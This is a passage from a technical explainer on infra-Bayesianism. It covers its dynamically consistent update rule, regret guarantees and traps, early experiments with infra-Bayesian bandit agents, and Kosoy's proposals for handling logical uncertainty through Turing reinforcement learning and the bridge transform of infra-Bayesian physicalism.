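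Suppose the coin shows heads. Under memberwise updating the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But an agent that would have said "tails" on tails has a constant of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding the constants gives "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0.5, so the agent should say "tails". An agent that would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails has constants of 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These give "heads" a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so this agent should say "heads".

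### An older form of the rule

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent way of updating that does not use a-measures. As Pires (2002) explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, an agent compares two options after an event by assigning both the same fixed outcome *h* if the event does not happen, then comparing the resulting plans by its original preferences. The infra-Bayesian rule does the same with *g* in place of *h*.

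The two approaches attach different outcomes to the case where the event doesn't occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured attaching the best possible prize, as if the agent were always disappointed that the event had occurred. For maximin preferences, this amounts to keeping only the distributions that gave the event its highest probability and conditioning those. When yellow wins a dollar, you would have received that prize, so their choice agrees with the infra-Bayesian update. When yellow wins nothing, their choice still keeps only the urn with 60 blue marbles, so you would bet on blue after planning to bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that every update rule then in use for maximin preferences reverses the plan in at least one of the two games. To be consistent in both, the agent has to attach the payoff it would have received if the event had not occurred.

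Hanany and Klibanoff's solution uses only ordinary probability distributions. Their rules condition some members of the credal set and drop the rest. Which members they drop depends on the options and on the plan the agent chose in advance. This dependence serves the same purpose as the constant in an a-measure.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

If the set contains a single probability distribution μ, the payoff from the ruled-out branches is one fixed number, $c=E_\mu[(1-L)g]$. It appears in every term of the update formula and cancels:

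$$\frac{\big(E_\mu[Lf]+c\big)-c}{\big(\Pr_\mu(L)+c\big)-c}=\frac{E_\mu[Lf]}{\Pr_\mu(L)}=E_\mu[f\mid L].$$

This is ordinary conditioning, so a Bayesian can ignore what would have happened in other branches and still be dynamically consistent. When the set has several members, each has its own constant, and the differences between the constants can change which member is the worst case.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) checked this special case in the first working implementation of the theory, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They compared an infra-Bayesian agent that had only one a-measure with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four problems. In each problem, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Given the same random numbers, the two agents made identical choices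 and had identical regret.

Conditioning fails when the observed event had probability zero, but the infra-Bayesian update fails when the denominator of its formula is zero. A zero denominator means that nothing the agent receives after the event can raise its guaranteed value. This happens whenever the agent's worst case lies entirely in other branches, even if the event is possible.

### A prior over infradistributions

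An agent that began with every distribution in one credal set would be so cautious that it could learn very little. Infra-Bayesian agents instead start with a list of hypotheses, each of them an infradistribution, and give each hypothesis a prior probability. If hypothesis $H_i$ has probability $w_i$, the value of a payoff is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\underline{E}_{H_i}(f).$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages the results across hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues call this average a classical mixture. They distinguish it from a Knightian mixture, which pools the members of several hypotheses without weights and takes the worst case over all of them.

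The hypotheses can be incomplete models, such as the copying model, which does not constrain the first bit of each pair. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to this model and 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit is a fair coin toss. The agent's probability that the bits in the next pair will match is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Its lower probability that the first bit of the pair will be 1 is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its upper probability is 3/4.

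After an observation, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by the denominator of its update formula. For an ordinary probability distribution, the denominator is the probability of the observation, so Bayes' rule is a special case here too.

Suppose the agent learns only that the next pair matched. The copying model gave this probability 1 and the coin-toss hypothesis gave it 1/2, so their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The probability of another match rises to 5/6. But the interval for the first bit of the following pair widens to between 1/6 and 5/6, because the agent has become more confident in a hypothesis that doesn't constrain that bit. If the agent learns instead that the pair did not match, it rules out the copying model and the interval shrinks to exactly 1/2.

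So Knightian uncertainty can grow or shrink as evidence comes in. Unlike Kosoy's earlier forecaster, the infra-Bayesian agent can keep its Knightian uncertainty about the free bits while it learns the rest.

### Beliefs that depend on lost payoffs

A belief is supposed to reflect the evidence, and the infra-Bayesian update also reflects what the agent would have gained if things had gone differently. In the urn, this makes a dramatic difference. Suppose you are considering an option that pays *r* dollars on red and *s* dollars on blue, where neither is more than 1. If yellow would have won a dollar, the option's value after "not yellow" is the minimum over β of

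$$\tfrac13r+\beta s+\tfrac23-\beta.$$

Since *s* is at most 1, the minimum is at β = 2/3 and equals *r*/3 + 2*s*/3. You therefore act exactly like someone who is two-thirds sure that the marble is blue. If yellow would have won nothing, the minimum is at β = 0, and after normalization the value is *r*. You then act like someone who is certain that the marble is red, even though the evidence was the same in both games.

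The weights on hypotheses can depend on lost payoffs in the same way. For example, the agent that is undecided between the copying model and fair coin tosses might see a 1 as the first bit of a pair. Neither hypothesis favours a 1 over a 0. But if the agent would have received nothing after a 0, the copying model loses all its weight, because in its worst case the bit is always a 0, so nothing the agent does after a 1 can raise the guaranteed value. If the agent would have received the highest possible payoff after a 0, the copying model's weight rises to 2/3.

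*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal introduction, describes *g* as how much you care about what happens in regions the evidence has ruled out. It asks why anyone should care about that, and sets *g* to zero for simplicity. Updated beliefs then no longer depend on payoffs in those regions, but updating is no longer dynamically consistent. For example, after learning "not yellow", you would bet on red even when yellow would have won a dollar.

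Pires defends memberwise updating, under which preferences after an event depend only on what can still happen. She argues that a person cautious enough to use maximin would not discard a distribution without being sure it was false. She also proves that memberwise updating is the only rule of this type that meets a weaker consistency condition, provided every member gives the event a positive probability. The condition is that if an option is worth the same as a sure amount *y* once the event has happened, then the plan "this option if the event happens, *y* if it doesn't" must be worth *y* beforehand. For example, under memberwise updating a bet on red is worth 1/3 after "not yellow". As the condition requires, a ticket that pays a dollar on red, a third of a dollar on yellow and nothing on blue has a lower expectation of exactly 1/3 before the draw. The drawback of memberwise updating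 is that the agent may abandon its own plans.

In reply, infra-Bayesians concede that an updated infradistribution contains more than evidence. It summarizes everything the agent needs to keep acting well, and this includes lost payoffs because the agent's original preferences did not treat the branches separately. Hanany and Klibanoff, following the economist Mark Machina, argue that any consistent way of updating such preferences must depend on more than the observed event. They also point out that dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayes' rule. On that view, a Bayesian's beliefs are independent of lost payoffs only because the constant those payoffs contribute happens to cancel.

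Kosoy noted in the interview that the agent could also choose a complete plan at the outset and never update. The update rule gives the same behaviour without requiring the agent to decide in advance what to do in every situation. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what somebody who adopts infra-Bayesianism in middle age should do. Kosoy's intuitive answer was that they should act as if they had been infra-Bayesian since birth, but with their actual past conduct as a constraint. The update rule does this automatically, because it takes into account what the person did before and what they would have done in other circumstances.

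This reply works well for an agent that only has to act. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how likely the marble is to be blue, since the answer is 2/3 in one game and 0 in the other. That person can keep the original credal set and the observations, and condition every member of the set on those observations to find the range of probabilities that the evidence allows. In both games the range for blue runs from 0 to 2/3, but acting on the worst case in that range brings back the reversal.

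## What an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed and what caution costs

An agent that follows the infra-Bayesian update rule sticks to its plans, but those plans can still earn very little reward. Learning theorists measure success by *regret*, the gap between a learner's reward and a benchmark. For an ordinary learner, the benchmark is the reward that somebody who knew the true environment could expect. An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses leave part of the environment unspecified, so its benchmark is the lower reward that somebody who knew a true hypothesis could guarantee.

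### Regret against a guarantee

Suppose an agent makes *N* decisions, one per round. A hypothesis *H* gives each action *a* a credal set *H*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent may observe next, and the action and the observation together determine a reward *r*. The highest expected reward per round that *H* guarantees is

$$v(H)=\max_a\ \min_{\mu\in H(a)}E_\mu[r].$$

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines the expected regret against *H* as

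$$\mathrm{Reg}_H(N)=N\,v(H)-\min_{\theta}\,E_\theta\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\Big],$$

where θ ranges over all environments that draw every observation from some distribution in *H*(*a*). The environment can pick a different distribution each round, and its choice can depend on the whole history and on the action the agent has just taken. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a way of acting whose regret per round tends to zero, as *N* grows, against every hypothesis in the class.

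In the copied-bits example, the second bit of each pair repeats the first. Before each pair, the agent may buy one share or none. A share that the two bits match costs 90 cents, and a share that the first bit is 1, or that it is 0, costs 50 cents. Each pays a dollar if it wins. Under the copying model, the share in a match guarantees a profit of 10 cents, while either of the others could lose 50 cents, so the benchmark is 10 cents a pair. A learner with low regret will eventually average about 10 cents a pair or more, whoever chooses the first bits.

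This benchmark is less informative when the set is looser. If a hypothesis adds that the first bit always has at least an 80% chance of being a 1, the benchmark rises to 30 cents. If the hypothesis instead allows any sequence of bits, no purchase is safe, so the benchmark is zero and an agent that never buys anything has no regret.

All three hypotheses can be true of the same environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the highest benchmark set by any true hypothesis. Here it must average about 30 cents.

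Regret depends only on how well an agent does in total, so good luck can offset mistakes. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst of everything else. One day it finds a coin in its pocket, which none of its hypotheses explains. It values the coin more than an unburnt hand, so it can touch the stove and still be ahead of its benchmark.

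We can add numbers to another of the post's examples. Suppose an agent loses a dollar for every 1 in a stream of bits, and has a useless button that costs 20 cents to press. The stream has a 1 at every square-free position (a number that no square larger than 1 divides) and a 0 elsewhere. A foolish agent presses the button for as long as the stream follows this pattern.

The foolish agent has low regret if its hypotheses only limit the chance of a 1 in each round. An adversary with full control of the bits could cost the agent a dollar a round by sending only 1s. If the adversary followed the pattern instead, the agent would lose only 81 cents a round, because about 61% of positions are square-free. An adversary with less control could not follow the pattern for long.

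If we add the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is a 0 and the rest can be either 0 or 1, an adversary who sends as many 1s as this allows costs the agent only 67 cents a round. The pattern costs the foolish agent more than that, so its regret is 14 cents a round. A rule that covers most of the pattern is enough to rule out this foolish behaviour, even if no hypothesis describes the pattern exactly.

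### Traps

Some classes of environments are impossible to learn. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move earns one dollar a round forever and going right earns nothing forever, and that in a second environment the payoffs are swapped. Over *N* rounds, an agent that goes left with probability *p* has an expected regret of (1 − *p*)*N* in the first environment and *pN* in the second. At least one of these is *N*/2 or more, however large *N* is.

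A *trap* is an action with irrevocable consequences. The agent cannot find out which move is the trap without risking those consequences. Credal sets don't help, because each of the two environments is itself a hypothesis with a single member. The forum post acknowledges that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do when there may be traps, although the real world is full of them, the most obvious being actions that kill the agent.

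The positive theorems therefore cover only problems in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. The simplest is the *bandit*, where every round offers the same actions with the same credal sets. If there are finitely many actions (or "arms"), the agent can mostly choose the one with the best average so far and keep trying the others, but less and less often. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees 40 cents for arm A. An adversary can make arm B pay better for a while and then lower its payoffs, but the agent goes back to A once B's average falls below A's. In the long run A's average cannot stay below 40 cents, so the agent's average ends up at 40 cents or more.

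Kosoy has also proved that worlds with finitely many hidden states are learnable, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever an adversary does within the limits of the hypothesis. These results give no rate of learning.

### A rate for infinitely many actions

An agent with infinitely many actions cannot try them all. In an example from Kosoy's thesis, a program sets the lengths of the red and green lights at two road junctions, and its reward is higher when drivers spend less time waiting. The average number of leisure trips from a residential district is constant but unknown. How those trips are split between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves.

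The usual theory of bandits requires each setting of the lights to have a fixed distribution of outcomes, which the residents' changing plans rule out. The theory of adversarial bandits lets the rewards change from round to round, but with infinitely many settings it requires the reward to vary regularly from one setting to the next. That assumption may fail here, because drivers might abruptly switch roads when a red light passes a certain length. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set varies regularly with the setting. Each hypothesis is a point in a space of *Z* dimensions and constrains the expected outcome of each action by *W* linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema average this much".

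The algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, then repeats that hypothesis's best action until the outcomes allow it to shorten the list substantially. So it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. While the true hypothesis is on the list, the chosen hypothesis's guaranteed reward is at least as high as the true one's. If the agent receives at least the chosen hypothesis's guaranteed reward, it meets its benchmark. If it receives less, the outcomes are evidence against that hypothesis.

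Apart from a term that hardly grows with *N*, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,Z^{2}\,W^{5/6}\sqrt N\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithms. *S* is small when a credal set only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes, and *R* depends on how the parameters are scaled. The average shortfall per round falls like $1/\sqrt N$, so it takes a hundred times as many rounds to cut it to a tenth. Doubling the number of dimensions quadruples the bound.

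The regret grows only logarithmically with *N* under a further condition. If a false hypothesis implies a payoff at least as high as the true one does, but leads the agent to choose an inferior action, the two hypotheses' predictions for that action must always differ by at least some fixed gap, so that taking the action reveals the error. Some repeated games against an opponent, with payoffs the agent does not know at first, satisfy this condition.

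Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that any upper bound of this kind must depend on *S*, *R* and *Z*, but the lower bounds do not match Kosoy's upper bound. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case, an older algorithm has a bound that depends on *Z*, where Kosoy's depends on *Z*². Nobody knew whether the dependence on *W* was necessary. Kosoy's algorithm also needs to know *N* in advance.

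The restriction to equations is serious. Kosoy describes a family of problems in which the sets come close to being defined by an inequality, and regret grows at least in proportion to $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where *D* is the dimension of the space of actions. That is $N^{0.8}$ for *D* = 11 and $N^{0.98}$ for *D* = 101, where the learner barely learns. "The first bit is a 1 at least 80% of the time" is also an inequality, but a learner with only a short list of such hypotheses avoids this difficulty.

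### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

Appel and Kosoy allow any kind of credal set and ask what makes a class of hypotheses hard to learn. Their answer adapts a measure from ordinary learning theory, the *decision-estimation coefficient*. Let $\hat M$ be the agent's current estimate of how the environment responds to each action, and let $\hat f(a)$ be the reward it expects from action *a* on that estimate. The agent chooses a distribution *p* over actions, and an imaginary opponent then chooses weights μ on the hypotheses, with a total of at most 1. For a tolerance ε, the coefficient is

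$$\min_{p}\ \max_{\mu}\Big\{E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[v(M)-\hat f(a)\big]\ :\ E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here *D* is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart using data. The arrow makes it one-sided, so the distance is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's credal set, because a wide set allows everything that a narrower set inside it allows. The coefficient is the most reward the agent could be missing because of hypotheses that its own actions would hardly distinguish from its estimate.

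For example, suppose the agent estimates that each of 1,000 levers pays a dollar half the time. For every lever, the class contains a hypothesis on which that lever pays 90% of the time and the others 50%. However the agent spreads its pulls, some lever gets at most one pull in 1,000. Under the hypothesis that favours this lever, it pays 40 cents more per pull on average than the agent expects, but the hypothesis's average squared distance from the estimate is only about 0.0001. If the tolerance is just large enough to admit this hypothesis, the coefficient is the full 40 cents. With two levers and the same tolerance, the coefficient is less than a tenth of a cent, because half of all pulls test each hypothesis.

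The main theorem turns this into a bound for an algorithm that re-estimates the environment every round and then plays the distribution *p* that keeps the coefficient low. Its regret is at most

$$2N\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2N\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/N},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, α limits how much reward they wrongly promise, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and β grows no faster than a logarithm, the regret grows roughly like $\sqrt N$. If the coefficient shrinks only like the cube root of ε, the bound is about $N^{5/6}$.

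The lower bound in that last case is only about $N^{3/4}$, so the exact rate is still open. But the two bounds together determine which classes can be learned with regret below some power $N^q$ with *q* < 1. A class can be learned this well if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimates are good enough, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

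The estimates come from a market, an idea Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds stray from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can hold more than that total, so none can keep profiting for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% failure probability, β is only ln(200,000), or about 12, however many rounds there are.

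The market also needs a pessimist, a trader that profits when the market predicts more reward than the learner receives. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 70 cents from an arm that actually pays 80, and the market keeps predicting 90. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimist has a reason to bet against it.

For Kosoy's linear bandits, the method reduces the dependence on dimension from *Z*² to *Z*. Appel and Kosoy also cover tasks that restart after *L* steps, so a trap can ruin only one attempt. In a world with *K* states and *A* actions, where a credal set limits what can happen at each step, the regret over *N* attempts is at most about $\sqrt{L^2K^3AN}$. The best earlier bound grew like $N^{2/3}$.

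Such bounds can take a long time to become informative. With 20 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about $1{,}400\sqrt N$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rewards are scaled so that the benchmark for one attempt is at most 1, so the formula improves on the trivial bound of $N$ only after about two million attempts. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

Logical induction has no corresponding result for actions. Its traders test prices, and a price can be accurate about everything the agent does without showing how much better the agent could do by acting differently. Appel and Kosoy's agent chooses actions partly to gain information, which is why its market can support a regret bound. But this market needs a list of hypotheses that is finite, or that a finite list can approximate, and at least one hypothesis must be true. A logical inductor has to prevent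 every efficient trader from exploiting it, and none of those traders has to be based on a true hypothesis.

### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues, who wrote the first working infra-Bayesian agent, tested what an agent gains and loses in practice by choosing for the worst case. They measured regret against the best policy for the true environment, the stricter, classical benchmark.

In one test, arm 1 pays a dollar with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may control them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least 40 cents a round on average, compared with 30 for arm 1. At worst, arm 1 would have paid 70 cents on average, and the agent earns 30 cents a round less than it could have. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better can fall short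 by 50 cents a round. But Aryal and colleagues compared their agent only with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. They note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, so the test shows that a dogmatic prior is dangerous, which Bayesians would not dispute.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible dollar behind. Their agent left the dollar whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

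In the "trap bandit", the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One gives one point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The published figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of that arm. Each pull in a risky world then yields 9.6 points less on average than a pull of the other arm, whereas avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses only 0.4 points a round.

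The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more but assigns no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesians in this table do assign one, and always choose the arm with the highest expected value:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
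| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once and then avoided it, as did a Bayesian with the right prior. The results of the Bayesian with the wrong prior are consistent with it pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe. Thompson sampling (acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis) barely helped that Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in about 99% of rounds.

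The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only if the Bayesian's prior underestimates the chance of a risky world. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, pulling it has the higher expected value only if that chance is below 4%, where 0.4 × 0.96 equals 9.6 × 0.04. A Bayesian who started at 5% or 50% would also avoid the trapped arm. The experiment supports worst-case choice for people who might be badly overconfident about safety, though they would score about 40 points less per run if they turn out to be right.

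Aryal and colleagues also note that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes, in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. They add that regret remains linear, growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Whether worst-case choice is too timid

Giving up 40 points to avoid a danger present in one world out of a hundred looks excessive. Infra-Bayesians reply that an agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and its prior can include tighter hypotheses as well as loose ones.

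In the test with intervals, the agent ignores arm 1 even if arm 1 keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, since an adversary could make the arm look attractive and then make it pay less often. But the agent had only one hypothesis. If we add a second, that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.65, and keep the true probabilities at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, both hypotheses are true. A learner with low regret against both must then average about 65 cents, which it can do only by pulling arm 1 most of the time. If an adversary lowers arm 1's probability of paying below 0.65, the second hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies, but the first still guarantees an average of about 40 cents in the long run.

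The reply works less well when finding out which hypothesis is true can mean large losses. Suppose we add to the trap bandit the hypothesis that the world is safe. A learner with low regret against that hypothesis would have to try the higher-reward arm many times. In a risky world, it would take 100 pulls on average to meet the first catastrophe, with an average loss of 960 points. That loss is far too large for a run of 100 rounds, but it would be well worth accepting over a million rounds, because always avoiding the higher-reward arm in a safe world would forgo 400,000 points. If the catastrophe killed the agent, however, it would be a trap in the strict sense, and no number of rounds would make the class learnable.

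A larger hypothesis class also takes longer to learn. It still has to contain a hypothesis that accounts for most of the agent's good luck, or the agent may go back to touching stoves. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes one way to build suitable hypotheses, which is to group the detailed states of a world into coarser ones and let credal sets cover whatever happens inside each group. The agent then has a guarantee for the full world without modelling its details.

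The forum post considers the simpler remedy of adding hypotheses of the form "the stove burns, and everything else causes me at most a certain average loss". The difficulty is choosing the period over which to average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypotheses have to specify how long that life is, which makes some of them impossible to test in time. For example, an agent that lives for a million rounds could entertain the hypothesis that a stove will burn it 500,000 times and then turn things to gold at every later touch. To test this, the agent would have to spend half its life touching the stove.

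## How infra-Bayesianism represents ignorance of mathematics

An infra-Bayesian agent may not know how its environment will respond, but the basic theory assumes that it knows everything its own hypotheses imply. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents the theory as an account of an agent that learns about an unknown environment, and that account does not involve mathematical sentences. Suppose one hypothesis is that a safe opens when somebody dials the decimal digit of π at position 10^100. The digit has only one possible value, so under this hypothesis one setting of the dial is certain to work. An agent that applied maximin to the hypothesis would dial the right digit at once, although no computer could ever calculate it.

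Kosoy has proposed three ways to extend the theory to this kind of ignorance. *Turing reinforcement learning*, which connects the agent to a computer, is a sketch from 2019 without theorems. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs, has exact definitions and proofs of their basic properties, but no results about learning. *Infra-Bayesian logic*, in which sentences stand for sets of distributions, is a draft with known errors and several conjectures.

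### An agent with a computer to experiment on

Kosoy came up with Turing reinforcement learning during a forum discussion with the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, and called it half-baked. In this setup, an agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time, and it treats the output like any other observation. The agent's prior includes the assumption that the computer gives consistent answers.

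A hypothesis can now describe part of the environment by naming a program. In the safe example, the hypothesis would be that the safe opens at whatever digit a certain program prints. This is an incomplete model because it allows all ten digits until the computer returns one. The agent can therefore consider the hypothesis without knowing the output. It can also decide which programs are worth running and when, whereas an ordinary learner has to calculate with every hypothesis in its prior.

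Kosoy's main example has two programs that compute the same function, one short and slow, the other long and fast. We can make this concrete with a machine that shows a new number every morning and lights a red or green lamp a minute later. The agent earns a dollar if it names the colour before the lamp lights. Program P₁ is 20 bits long and works out the colour in ten hours. Program P₂ is 2,000 bits long and takes a second.

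Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the lamp follows P₁, and H₂ the hypothesis that it follows P₂. Both are true. If each day's colour rules out about half of the remaining false hypotheses, the agent needs roughly 20 days to single out H₁ and 2,000 days to single out H₂. But H₁ is no use by itself, because P₁ produces its answer ten hours late.

The agent can use its spare computing time instead. It runs P₁ and various fast programs on numbers it chooses, compares the outputs, and so learns a purely mathematical hypothesis M, that P₁ and P₂ always agree. H₁ and M together imply H₂, so they guarantee the same payoff. The agent watches the lamp for 20 days instead of 2,000 and makes about 2,000 comparisons on the computer. At ten hours each, the comparisons would take more than two years on one processor but less than a day on a thousand.

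Kosoy wanted a theorem that covers all such cases, showing that the number of physical observations an agent needs depends only on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the number of computer experiments only on the complexity of the mathematical one. She thought such a theorem plausible but did not prove it. It would still leave a practical problem, because it would count experiments but not the effort of finding the right candidate. There are 2^2000 programs of 2,000 bits, and an agent that tried them one by one would never reach P₂.

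### What the agent would believe about unproved statements

The agent learns M from a pattern among settled cases. Once the two programs have agreed on a few thousand inputs, the agent relies on P₂ for inputs on which nobody has run P₁. In the same way, it could come to rely on a slow program always printing 0, 1 or 2. So a Turing reinforcement learner could act on a mathematical statement before anyone had proved it. Logical inductors have been proved to do this too.

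Frequencies are harder to represent, since the digits of π are not random draws, but the digits can satisfy a rule about totals. Suppose the agent has learned that at most 150 of the next 1,000 digits are sevens, and somebody offers it 1,000 shares, one for each digit. Each share costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if its digit is not a 7. A single share could lose all 80 cents, since any particular digit could be a 7 under the rule. All 1,000 together cost 800 dollars and pay at least 850, so the agent buys them all, even though its probability for a 7 at each position still ranges from 0 to 1.

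The approach gives no answer for the digit at position 10^100. A regret bound limits how much reward an agent misses, and no reward can depend on this digit unless something computes it, so no credence in it would reduce the agent's reward. Kosoy does not regard this as a defect. She pointed out in the 2019 discussion that an agent will never run any program for more than some small finite time. Demski suggested that reasoning about longer computations might still be useful, but Kosoy doubted that formal logic would achieve anything tractable here that a simpler method could not.

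### Joint beliefs about physics and programs

In episode 14 of AXRP, in 2022, Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism deals with logical uncertainty to some extent and that Turing reinforcement learning deals with it better. Turing reinforcement learning was also her starting point for physicalism. She did not think physicalism added anything about logical uncertainty itself, but it uses logical uncertainty to solve the problem of *naturalized induction*, which is how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

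A learner like Solomonoff's predicts its own observations, so it can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. The hypothesis must also include rules for finding the learner's camera among all the particles, and these can take longer to describe than the laws. Such a learner also gives some absurd ideas too much probability. For example, the idea that a constant of nature doubles when every pixel goes black is a short addition to a theory of pixels, but a very long addition to a theory of the universe. An agent with a towel over its camera might therefore give this idea a substantial probability.

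*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) begins with a description of the universe that has no privileged observer. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code. To do this, it needs a criterion for whether a universe is running a given program.

In their theory, a *computational universe* assigns one output to every program on a finite list. Most computational universes give some programs the wrong output; in some, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 prints 16. Computational universes play the same role as plausible worlds in logical induction, but they need not respect even propositional logic. A hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over computational universes and states of the physical world. It might link the colour of a lamp to a program's output without specifying that output.

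### The bridge transform

Let α be the set of computational universes compatible with everything in the physical world. If they all agree on a program's output, the world is running that program. "Running" is meant very broadly here. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren's explanation of Kosoy's revised version of the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. The world runs this computation if somebody types it into a working calculator, does it in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

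The *bridge transform* turns a hypothesis about physics and program outputs into beliefs about which programs the world is running. It considers distributions over triples, each made up of the true computational universe, the set α and the physical state. A distribution belongs to the result if it passes two tests:

1. The true computational universe is always a member of α.
2. Choose any rule that replaces computational universes with others, and apply it to the first item of each triple. Discard the cases in which the replacement is not in α, and then ignore α. The original hypothesis must permit what remains.

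The idea behind the second test is that if the physical world does not determine an output, changing that output should not turn a permitted belief into a forbidden one.

Suppose a single program prints 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1. The hypothesis leaves the output completely open. If the world is not running the program, α contains both outputs, so the second test requires the lamp's behaviour to be permissible under either. The probability of "not running, lamp on" is therefore at most 0.2, the smaller of 0.2 and 0.9, and the probability of "not running, lamp off" is at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.1. Together, these give a probability of at most 0.3 that the world is not running the program, so the probability that it is running the program is at least 0.7.

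Kosoy and Appel prove the general formula. If $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions of physical states under the two outputs, then

$$\overline{P}(\text{not running})=\sum_x\min\big(\phi_0(x),\phi_1(x)\big)=1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the lamp always displays the output, this distance is 1 and the program is certainly running. If the lamp has nothing to do with the program, the distance is zero, and it is possible that nothing runs the program.

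They also prove that the transform behaves sensibly when someone adds detail to the physical description or narrows the hypothesis. Under suitable assumptions, the new theory evaluates plans the same way as the old one in the older setting, where a sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment.

### Why a single distribution will not do

In reply to a reader's question, Kosoy said that ordinary probability theory could not support the same construction, because the bridge transform of a Bayesian hypothesis degenerates and implies that more or less every program is always running.

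The lamp that has nothing to do with the program shows why. Suppose the agent's belief is now a single distribution, which gives each output probability 1/2. Let *w* be the total weight of the cases in which the world is not running the program. In the second test, we may replace every output with 0. All of *w* then moves to output 0, where it joins the cases in which the program runs and prints 0. The agent's distribution allows output 0 a weight of only 1/2, so those other cases can have at most 1/2 − *w*. By the same argument, the cases in which the program runs and prints 1 can have at most 1/2 − *w*. The grand total is therefore at most

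$$w+2\left(\tfrac12-w\right)=1-w.$$

Probabilities must add up to 1, so *w* must be zero. (The theory also allows distributions with a smaller total, but the missing weight then belongs to no case.) The program is running in every distribution that adds up to 1, even though nothing in the world depends on it.

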